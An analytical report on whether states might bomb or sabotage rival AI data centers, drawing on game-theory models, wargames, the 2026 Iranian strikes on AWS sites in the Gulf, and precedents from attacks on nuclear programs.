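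The Chinese-language coverage was hostile. 华侨网 accused CNAS of treating a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, but noted that a think tank's report is not American policy. It quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to bomb data centers because of how China might or might not use them in future. In China itself, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* ("AI expert: America talks wildly of attacking Chinese data centers because it is getting desperate", 2026) reported the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute.

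Neither article is a statement of Chinese policy, but both suggest how easily a rival could mistake an exercise for preparation. CNAS says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of strikes could help create the program it is meant to stop, by convincing Chinese leaders that they need AGI to protect themselves.

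### Reasoning without a case

Robert Johnson's 1964 study shows that an expert can work out where a plan might fail even with no precedent to go on. Nobody had yet bombed a nuclear program in peacetime, but most of the practical difficulties he foresaw have since arisen in some form with Iran. Fuhrmann and Kreps were less successful in 2012 at judging how likely an attack on Iran was, even though they had past attacks to work from.

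The experts on AI are probably more reliable on the same kind of question. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection to MAIM identifies a flaw in its logic, which anyone can check without waiting for a war. Burdette and Demelash's variables show what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Their judgment that the risk of war is "low" is much harder to check, because they give no number and the word can cover very different risks. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade, which would be alarming if the war could become nuclear.

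Better evidence could settle some of the disagreements. Developers can measure how much AI speeds up their own research, which would help show whether a lead of a few months could become decisive. Intelligence agencies can test how well they track foreign programs, though they are unlikely to publish the results. It is much harder to find out in advance whether a president would risk nuclear war over a data center, and some researchers use simulated crises to study this.

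## Simulations of strikes on AI and the 2026 attacks on data centers

Researchers have simulated attacks on AI in two main ways. Some calculate how much the damage, or the threat of it, would change an AI race, and others ask people to play governments in a crisis. The results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. Since March 2026 there has also been evidence from a real war, in which Iran damaged Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf.

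### How long a strike would delay an AI program

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if rivals can seriously damage each other's programs. A quantitative model posted on an internet forum estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if it lost some of its compute in an attack.

The author first sets a target in "effective compute," the amount of processing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the processing, each chip counts double. The author then projects each country's stock of chips from published forecasts. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the strike, because the author expects it to lose some of its access to foreign chips. Software improves faster when researchers have more compute, since they need it for experiments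 and for AI systems that help with the research. Finally, the author removes some of a country's compute and measures how much later it reaches the target.

| What the attacker destroys | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Between 50 and 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Chip production | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but much less if the strike comes late |
| Both | A similar peak, but late strikes remain more useful |
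| Both, plus 90 percent of all new compute every month | The longest delay |

Destroying data centers alone achieves little because most of the compute a growing program will use does not exist yet. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock triples every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. A year later the country has 210 units instead of 300, which puts it about four months behind. After two years it has 810 instead of 900 and is only about five weeks behind. If the attacker also destroys 90 percent of the new compute, the country stays at a tenth of its planned stock, or about two years behind.

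An attack on chip production reduces those future additions. It works best early, because a country close to its goal may already have most of the chips it needs.

The target can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's remaining compute, and the company uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and chip production. If the leading company had 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and an attack destroyed half of the total, pooling would give it 45, more than twice what it had before. A weak strike could therefore speed up the target's AI program.

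In every scenario, an attack in the final year of development delayed superintelligence by three years at most. The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years, which is close to the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected from bombing China's nuclear plants.

The conclusion that strikes can delay superintelligence but not prevent it follows largely from the model's assumptions. The author assumes that compute keeps growing quickly, that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and that the target's government pays whatever is needed to keep racing. The author concedes that private investors would probably be reluctant to finance data centers that a rival was bombing. The delay would be longer if governments did not replace that money, or if progress depended more on physical compute and less on software. The model covers only attacks on compute and its supply, so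 it can't show the effect of losing researchers or electricity.

Its political lessons depend less on these numbers. A multi-year delay would require hitting several dozen sites, many of them on the home territory of a nuclear power. The author thinks this would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets to destroy and less ability to reach them. China also relies on imported chips, so destroying America's chip supply would damage China's own program.

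The time gained might also be less useful for safety research. An attacked country would have good reason to move its research into protected facilities under military control and to put new weapons ahead of safety. Bombing data centers to give safety researchers more time could therefore make the race more secretive.

### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

Two RAND papers use game theory to examine why rivals would race or sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does.

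In an invented example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a country gets one more by sabotaging, so both do it and each gets 2 instead of 3.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry less stable. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which usually help cooperation by letting players punish a cheat later. A country that wins the race to AGI may no longer have to fear punishment, which could explain the result. In a further version, risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate for both countries, which could make cooperation worthwhile.

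Sabotage dominates only under certain rankings of the payoffs. In the invented example, if sabotaging a peaceful rival brought retaliation that lowered the attacker's payoff by more than one unit, neither country would gain by striking first and mutual restraint would be stable. The United States and the Soviet Union had serious reasons to fear retaliation, and neither bombed the other's nuclear program. Deciding which payoffs describe the real rivalry requires evidence from outside game theory.

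Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not let either country attack. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of winning, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The countries are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma when

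(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than 10, so both countries race. If c were above 16, mutual restraint would be stable. Mutual racing would be stable too, so each country would still need assurance that the other was holding back.

Abraham and colleagues don't model sabotage, but their inequality helps show how a threat of it might work. If sabotage would cancel most of the advantage of racing, x might rise to 0.45. The gain from racing would then fall to 0.05 × 80 = 4, below the cost of 10, and restraint would become possible. But this assumes that sabotage would predictably handicap only the country that races. If a rival might also sabotage a country that was holding back, the threat would give that country much less reason to hold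 back.

In a repeated version of the game, countries also earn something from ordinary AI in every round before AGI arrives. With the original figures, racing has a net advantage of 16 − 10 = 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint can hold as long as slow development earns at least 0.7 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder when countries think AGI is close, which is also when a rival would have most reason to consider an attack.

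Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they give both countries the same payoffs, information and view of the risks. These assumptions leave out much of what causes preventive war in Fearon's theory, where one side expects to decline and may misjudge the other. The model also includes losses from conflict in c, which both countries bear equally, whereas an attacker would hope to do most of the damage to its rival.

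### People playing governments

In tabletop games, people make decisions that a mathematical model would fix in advance. Participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises discuss a national security crisis with someone playing the president's national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on a series of these exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive American response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI largely determine the danger, although a more aggressive response need not mean an attack.

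Players of another game, Intelligence Rising, did turn to force. They typically form four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The developers say this concern has grown over time.

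The games show that informed people can persuade themselves to attack once they accept that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, but not how often real governments would do so. Organizers usually make the arrival of very powerful AI a premise of the game, whereas a president would have to be convinced that it was real. Players also risk nothing by starting a war, and a losing team may attack because it has no other way to win.

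### The attacks of March 2026

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

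UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, but the evidence is less clear for the one in Bahrain. Amazon said a drone had landed near the building there. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to an AWS statement that Fortune (2026) reported. AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centers that can take over if another fails. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard disaster recovery plan, which relies on the other zones in the region. Customers of banks, delivery services and other businesses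 lost access to their apps.

Amazon underestimated how long repairs would take. 404 Media reported that the company first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. On April 30 it estimated several months, with 37 services in the UAE still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was working on replacements but gave no completion date.

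Customers recovered much faster than the data centers did. Several companies were running again within days after moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States or Asia, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had to move its own website. By September, most affected customers had restored their services elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach.

These events give some support to the forum model's assumption that surviving capacity can make up for a strike. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so the Gulf sites were a small part of its business. But moving a bank's website is much easier than moving a large AI training run, which may need tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. The six months of disruption also don't show how quickly data centers can be rebuilt, because Amazon had little reason to hurry back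 to a war zone. A government that thought it was racing for superintelligence might work much faster.

### Why Iran struck

Iranian state television said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked the data centers in March "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy military and intelligence work. About ten days later, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31, Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies, according to a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech.

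The IRGC later claimed more attacks, with varying confirmation.

| Claimed attack | Iran's stated reason | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon in Bahrain, early April | Retaliation for the killing of Iranians | A source told the Financial Times of damage, and Bahrain reported a fire at an unnamed company's site |
| Oracle in Dubai, early April | The same | The UAE government denied it |
| Amazon in Bahrain, July | Retaliation for American strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear plant | None from Amazon when the claim appeared |

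Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) covers the first of these. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes the IRGC's claim to have hit both companies. Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* lists a report of the UAE's denial. The July claim comes from w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

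Iran did not say it attacked the data centers out of fear of what the United States or the Gulf states might build with AI. The attacks were retaliation within a war, so they do not meet the definition of a preventive strike. They also targeted cloud services used by banks and shops, rather than a project to build AGI.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, suggests three possible motives. Iran may have wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to damage or learn about military uses of the cloud, or to disrupt daily life. The first comes closest to an attack on AI development, because the Gulf states had been attracting AI investment with cheap land and energy, but frightening investors away would mainly punish those states for their ties with the United States. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know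 whether any military used the sites and could not have been confident that the strikes would weaken one.

The Georgia Tech researcher offers a simpler explanation, that Iran hit the data centers because it could. They were large and fragile and had no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that reached civilian targets hit airports and hotels as well as data centers. Four hits on data centers are therefore weak evidence that Iran gave them priority.

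On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. After this and the Gulf strikes, it is hard to argue that governments at war would regard data centers as off limits. But the strikes don't show that a government would start a war to destroy one. Iran was already bombing the UAE and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons, so striking their data centers carried none of the risk that the United States or China would take by attacking the other's AI program.

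### When a data center is a lawful target

The rules for choosing targets during a war are separate from the rules on starting one. An attacker may strike a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the Amazon sites. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on U.S. military premises. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a data center's use must treat it as civilian, and so may not bomb it.

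A site that serves both civilian and military customers can be a lawful target. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require an attacker to weigh the damage to its civilian parts and reduce it where feasible. RUSI notes that this is difficult because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers and can move work between sites.

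The test would be especially hard to meet for a strike meant to stop a future AI system. According to Just Security, a data center can be a target only if it is in military use now or is expected with near certainty to be, and having once been used to train a military AI model is not enough. A government that bombed a commercial training site because a rival might later turn the resulting model into a weapon would be relying on the kind of speculation the rule excludes.

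### Protecting the next data centers

Cloud companies design their sites to survive hackers, power failures and natural disasters, but not military attack. According to UNIDIR, data centers are often the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the American energy executive Joe Dominguez asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. He exaggerates how easily one drone could wreck an entire campus, but insurers do have to consider repeated attacks.

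By September, the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that the largest AI sites are too big and hot to bury easily, so building underground might protect only smaller ones.

UNIDIR warns that if a military spreads its computing across borders, its enemy might feel compelled to attack sites in neutral states far from the fighting. The analyst Sam Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common as AI grows in importance, and not only in the Middle East (Kahn, 2026).

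## Which features of the nuclear cases carry over to AI

The attacks on nuclear programs are still the only evidence of what happens when a state strikes a rival's program to keep it from succeeding. Iran has damaged data centers, but those were commercial sites hit during a war. How well the nuclear evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of program are. The comparison matters most for the United States and China, which lead in AI and have the most reason to fear each other's progress.

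### Finding a program and measuring its progress

A large AI site is about as hard to hide as a reactor. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks the AI industry, counted the campus's cooling units in commercial satellite photographs. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the equipment inside could draw. The northern buildings look nearly identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably hold no powerful AI chips. Spinning fans and what looked like water vapor suggested that other buildings were in use.

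Cottier and Bye combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that about 113,000 of its chips were running at Horinger. Together, they perform about as well as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but the uncertainty is about quantity, whereas American analysts in 1963 got the type of facility wrong when they mistook a Chinese uranium plant for a plutonium reactor.

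Computing power that a country rents abroad is harder to count. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year. That is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and none of it is in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express the hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate of the total.

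A government that knew exactly how many chips its rival had still would not know how close that rival was to AGI. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the American developer Anthropic with its cooperation, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

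Outsiders know less than METR did. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. A foreign intelligence agency would have to steal the internal data and then interpret it, and METR's staff found the interpretation difficult.

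The nuclear experience carries over to AI in part. An attacker can find a rival's main buildings but can't measure how close the rival is to AGI, because nobody knows how many chips, or what test score, that would take. Nuclear inspectors had a much easier job, since they could measure Iran's uranium in kilograms and knew roughly how many kilograms make a bomb.

### Dependence on a few sites

By August 2026, Horinger had used about 11 percent of all the units Huawei had sold of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers in China in 2023, but most were not built for AI on this scale.

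China's program is therefore concentrated, but it does not depend on any single site. Destroying Horinger would leave almost nine-tenths of the 910C chips intact, along with everything China rents abroad.

American sites are much larger. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, or more than a million H100s. Companies are planning bigger ones, including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warn that a significant share of economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen such campuses. Even so, an attacker would have to hit dozens of targets.

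The supply of chips is a narrower chokepoint, and the United States can restrict it without bombing anything. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against three things that had kept Chinese developers close behind: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. France had similar leverage over Osirak because it alone supplied the reactor's fuel. A government that can cut off a rival program's supplies has less reason to bomb it, although the pressure also pushes the rival to make its own, as China is now doing with Huawei.

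The nuclear programs' dependence on a few sites partly carries over to AI. Iran's dispersed program is a reasonable comparison, but Iraq's and Syria's single reactors are poor ones.

### What survives an attack

After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq's physicists used what they knew to start again with a different method. AI researchers could do the same after a strike, and they would have more left to work with than the physicists did.

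Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is the closest parallel in the nuclear cases to a trained model, since it seems to have outlasted the plants that made it. But each cylinder of uranium is in only one place, where bombs can bury it, while a developer can keep copies of its model weights in several countries. Some companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that no attack could eliminate every copy.

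These open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) reports that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. A country that lost every model it had built could therefore start again about three or four months behind the best public models, provided it still had enough chips. The real gap is probably wider, because companies have stronger models they have not released.

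Few chips are likely to be idle. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). But a government could take chips from shops and banks and give them to researchers, while a centrifuge program has no comparable reserve of machines doing other work.

The inability of bombing to remove a program's knowledge and material carries over to AI, and more strongly than in the nuclear cases. If bombing could not remove them from Iran, it would remove even less from a leading AI power.

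### The time to rebuild

Robert Johnson thought in 1964 that China would need four or five years to recover from an attack on its nuclear plants. Iran has not visibly rebuilt its three main enrichment sites in the almost eighteen months since they were struck. Nobody has destroyed a large AI training site, so estimates of how long it would take to replace one have to be based on the supply of parts.

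For the United States, the scarce parts may be electrical. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone found that factories in China make most or all of the world's supply of many critical components, and that buyers wait years for some of them. It expected China to slow deliveries if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. How fast the United States could rebuild would then depend partly on the country most likely to have attacked it.

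The hard part for China would be replacing the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In a related analysis, Epoch AI identifies Huawei's main constraint until about 2028 as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI chips busy.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that its computing power will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. At that rate, China would need roughly 20 months to replace the site's current computing power after a strike. It could do so sooner by diverting chips from other sites, or much sooner if it could buy American ones. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips,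 delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The nuclear cases are a partial guide to how an AI program would rebuild after a strike. As in Iraq, much depends on whether foreign suppliers will help. But unlike the owner of a single reactor, an AI developer can keep working at its other sites while it rebuilds.

### What a delay is worth in a close race

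Governments that bombed nuclear programs wanted to keep their rivals from getting a bomb for as long as possible, and a few months more or less made little difference. In AI, however, the leaders are only a few months apart. If China is three months behind the United States, a strike that delayed Chinese developers by six months would triple the American lead, and one that delayed American developers by six months would put China three months ahead.

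That advantage might not last. Raschka measured how far behind several major open-weight models were when their developers released them:

| Model | Days behind the best public closed model |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap has stayed between about two and six months since 2024, although the Chinese companies among these developers had far less compute than their American rivals. Followers have probably kept up partly by learning from the leaders' published research and model outputs. A follower that lost six months to an attack could recover some of that time the same way, unless the new American restrictions prevent it. Parekh's newsletter describes a scenario in which the American lead grows to nine months as those restrictions take effect. A leader that lost six months would have nobody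 to copy until someone overtook it, but the attack would also slow the followers that had been learning from it.

A strike whose effect wears off is worthwhile only if the target would otherwise have made a decisive advance before then. Faster progress makes this more likely. In a hypothetical case, a target with a 2 percent chance of such an advance each month would have a 4 percent chance if progress doubled in speed.

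| Length of the delay | Chance of a decisive advance in that time, at the old pace | At twice the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 11% | 22% |
| 12 months | 22% | 39% |
| 24 months | 38% | 62% |

At the doubled pace, a six-month delay prevents as much as a twelve-month delay did before, so a government that accepted METR's central estimate would see more value in a short delay. Under the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models, a twelve-month delay would prevent a decisive advance 29 percent of the time instead of 39 percent. The monthly chances behind these figures are guesses, and no intelligence agency could supply better ones. The table also implies that a six-month delay would usually prevent nothing decisive, and the attacker would have risked a war for no benefit.

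Fast progress also makes a strike harder to prepare. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs took four and a half months to produce a plan for bombing China's nuclear plants. The best open-weight models currently trail the best closed models by less time than that. By the time officials had identified the right buildings and debated the law, the rival might have already trained and copied the model they feared.

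### A last moment to act

Menachem Begin wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could release radioactive material. Switching on a data center creates no such hazard, so an attacker could bomb it a year after it starts running with much the same effect on the people nearby.

The end of a training run is the closest equivalent, since the developer can then copy the finished weights to other sites. But satellites can't detect when a run ends, and developers train one model after another, so it isn't obvious which run is the last that matters.

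Another possible deadline is the point at which AI takes over most AI research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the policy with her colleagues' findings and thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. That judgment took an 11-week investigation and a close reading of the policy, even though the company cooperated. Two hostile governments are therefore unlikely to agree on whether a secret program has crossed a similar threshold.

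The deadline does not carry over to AI. Without one, a government would not face the pressure that made Begin act four weeks after the French election, but it could also never be sure that waiting was safe. A government that expected a rival's research to speed up suddenly might feel as hurried as Begin did, with much less evidence to act on.

### Nuclear retaliation

Outside an ongoing war, Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programs only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and James Fearon doubts that AGI would free either country from the fear of them. The closest precedents are therefore the 1950 debate over attacking the Soviet Union and the 1969 Soviet threat to China's nuclear program, neither of which led to an attack.

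An American strike on a Chinese data center would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and it could respond in kind against American data centers. The greater risk is that Chinese commanders would misunderstand what was under attack. China's reaction to the bombing of Iran in June 2025 gives some reason to worry that they would.

China officially denounced the raid as a "dangerous display of hegemony." Its response was otherwise fairly muted, considering its economic ties and strategic partnership with Iran, according to a US Air Force think tank study described in The Washington Times (2026). State media showed more concern about China itself. Soon after the raid, the national broadcaster interviewed an engineering professor from the Chinese armed forces, who said China needed advanced defenses for its underground nuclear sites.

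According to the study, the raid may have stirred wider fears in Chinese defense circles about "the security of China's own nuclear deterrent capabilities." Chinese strategists had worried about American precision weapons for years, and the bombers had now flown from the United States to the middle of a hostile country without being detected. China has no comparable bunker-busting bombs. Golden Dome, the planned American national missile defense, could add to the concern, since China would need to be confident that the weapons that survived a first strike could get through it.

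This is thin evidence of what China's leaders think. An interview with one professor shows what the state was willing to broadcast, and a professor of military engineering has a professional interest in stronger bunkers. An air force institute may also be biased towards finding that an air force operation made an impression. But the concern is plausible because China has so much underground. The Pentagon says China has thousands of buried military facilities and builds more every year, and press accounts mention some 3,000 miles of tunnels.

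If Chinese officers believe that American bombers threaten their nuclear forces, they could mistake a raid on a data center in Inner Mongolia for the start of an attack on those forces. An American president might not have time to explain what the real target was.

An attacker could reduce this danger by choosing targets outside the rival's territory. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centers will be at home, where they are safe from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." But companies from both countries have invested heavily in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly. They think China is more likely to use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to their sites there.

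The strikes that governments carried out therefore do not carry over on this point. Only the ones they considered against nuclear-armed rivals do.

### Private owners and civilian users

Governments owned the reactors and enrichment plants in the nuclear cases, and few civilians noticed when they stopped working. Companies own most of the large AI sites, which often serve ordinary customers as well as researchers, and Horinger probably has a wide range of users too. The Gulf attacks showed that one hit on such a site can harm many organizations that have no part in its owner's dispute.

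Private ownership also affects how well a program is protected. In the Gladstone study, a former OpenAI researcher describes a security flaw that went unfixed for months after colleagues reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated. The study attributes the weaknesses to a habit of valuing speed over security, which is understandable in a company three months ahead of its competitors. The managers of a secret state weapons program face less of this commercial pressure.

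A government may also find it harder to make promises about a program it does not run. Saddam Hussein could have ordered his scientists to stop, but an American president who wanted to reassure China would need the agreement of several AI companies and their investors, or new powers over them. This worsens the commitment problem, because the rival has to trust the companies' future conduct as well as the government's.

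Osirak and Bushehr had declared civilian purposes, so the difficulty of judging a plant by its possible use carries over to AI. But the nuclear cases offer no parallel for a target that millions of people depend on, or for one whose owner is independent of the state.

### Trade between the rivals

The attackers in the nuclear cases bought almost nothing from their targets, whereas the United States still buys a great deal from China. U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) puts the American deficit in goods with China at $15.2 billion for that month. Imports exceed the deficit, so China supplied at least $15.2 billion of goods, or nearly 5 percent of all American goods imports.

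The direct trade tie between the United States and China is weaker than you might expect from the size of their economies. In July the United States had larger trade deficits with Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan than with China. But a war with China would disrupt much of that trade too, since factories in those countries use Chinese parts, and ships from Taiwan would have to leave a war zone.

The United States and China would each damage their own AI industry by attacking the other's, because American data centers need Chinese transformers and generators, while Chinese developers have relied on American chips. Chips and AI equipment also led a rise of 10 percent or more in Chinese exports in 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Exports in 2026* (2026).

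Leaders' expectations of future trade may matter more than present trade, as Dale Copeland argues, and in AI those expectations are getting worse. With its November restrictions, the United States is trying to end Chinese access to the best foreign computing. If it succeeds, China will have less to lose from attacking American AI and more reason to resent it, somewhat as Japan did when the United States cut off its oil in 1941. But China can still make its own chips and buy most other things freely, so its position is much less desperate than Japan's was.

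Economic ties do not carry over, so the nuclear record neither promises restraint between the United States and China nor rules it out.

### Sabotage as a closer precedent

Most of these differences make an open attack on a Chinese or American data center less likely than the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran. They have less effect on the likelihood of covert sabotage, which Iran's enemies tried for more than a decade before bombing the country.

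The risk of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to think sabotage is the closer precedent. The victim of a computer worm or a mysterious fire may not know whom to blame, and would hesitate to start a nuclear war over it. Sabotage is also cheap. The Gladstone report describes one method, with the details removed, and estimates that it would cost as little as $20,000 and could close a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and Gladstone sells security advice, so it has reason to stress the danger. But the report also describes an actual attempt on an American company's data center, aimed at a component whose loss would have closed the whole site for months.

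A short delay also matters more in AI. Stuxnet set Iran back by two years at most, and even that is disputed. If the leader in an AI race is three months ahead, delaying it by four months would put the follower in front.

The access that lets an intruder sabotage a model may also let the intruder copy it. Gladstone heard of another attack in which someone stole intellectual property from an AI data center. Israel, by contrast, did not gain centrifuges by blowing them up. An attacker that can steal a model's weights may prefer to leave the program running and keep stealing.

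There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the years of sabotage there do not prove that a nuclear-armed country would tolerate the same treatment. Damage to software may also be easier to repair. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one, whereas operators at Natanz had to replace their broken machines. Finally, the United States and Israel tried sabotage first, found that Iran's program kept growing, and then bombed it, so sabotage was not an alternative to bombing. A government that feared for its survival might move from one to the other much faster.

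The evidence about sabotage is worse as well. Everyone knows when a reactor has exploded, but successful sabotage may look like an accident or an engineering failure forever. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent operations that went wrong or that somebody wanted to boast about.

An attack on a leading AI program would probably begin with sabotage, the only method from the nuclear cases that two nuclear powers could plausibly use on each other without expecting a war. If sabotage failed, the cases that involved bombing would be a better guide to what might happen next. Neither precedent suggests that the target would give up. Iran responded to the explosion at Natanz in April 2021 by enriching uranium to 60 percent within a week, and an AI developer that discovered sabotage could ask its government for money, guards and secrecy just as quickly.
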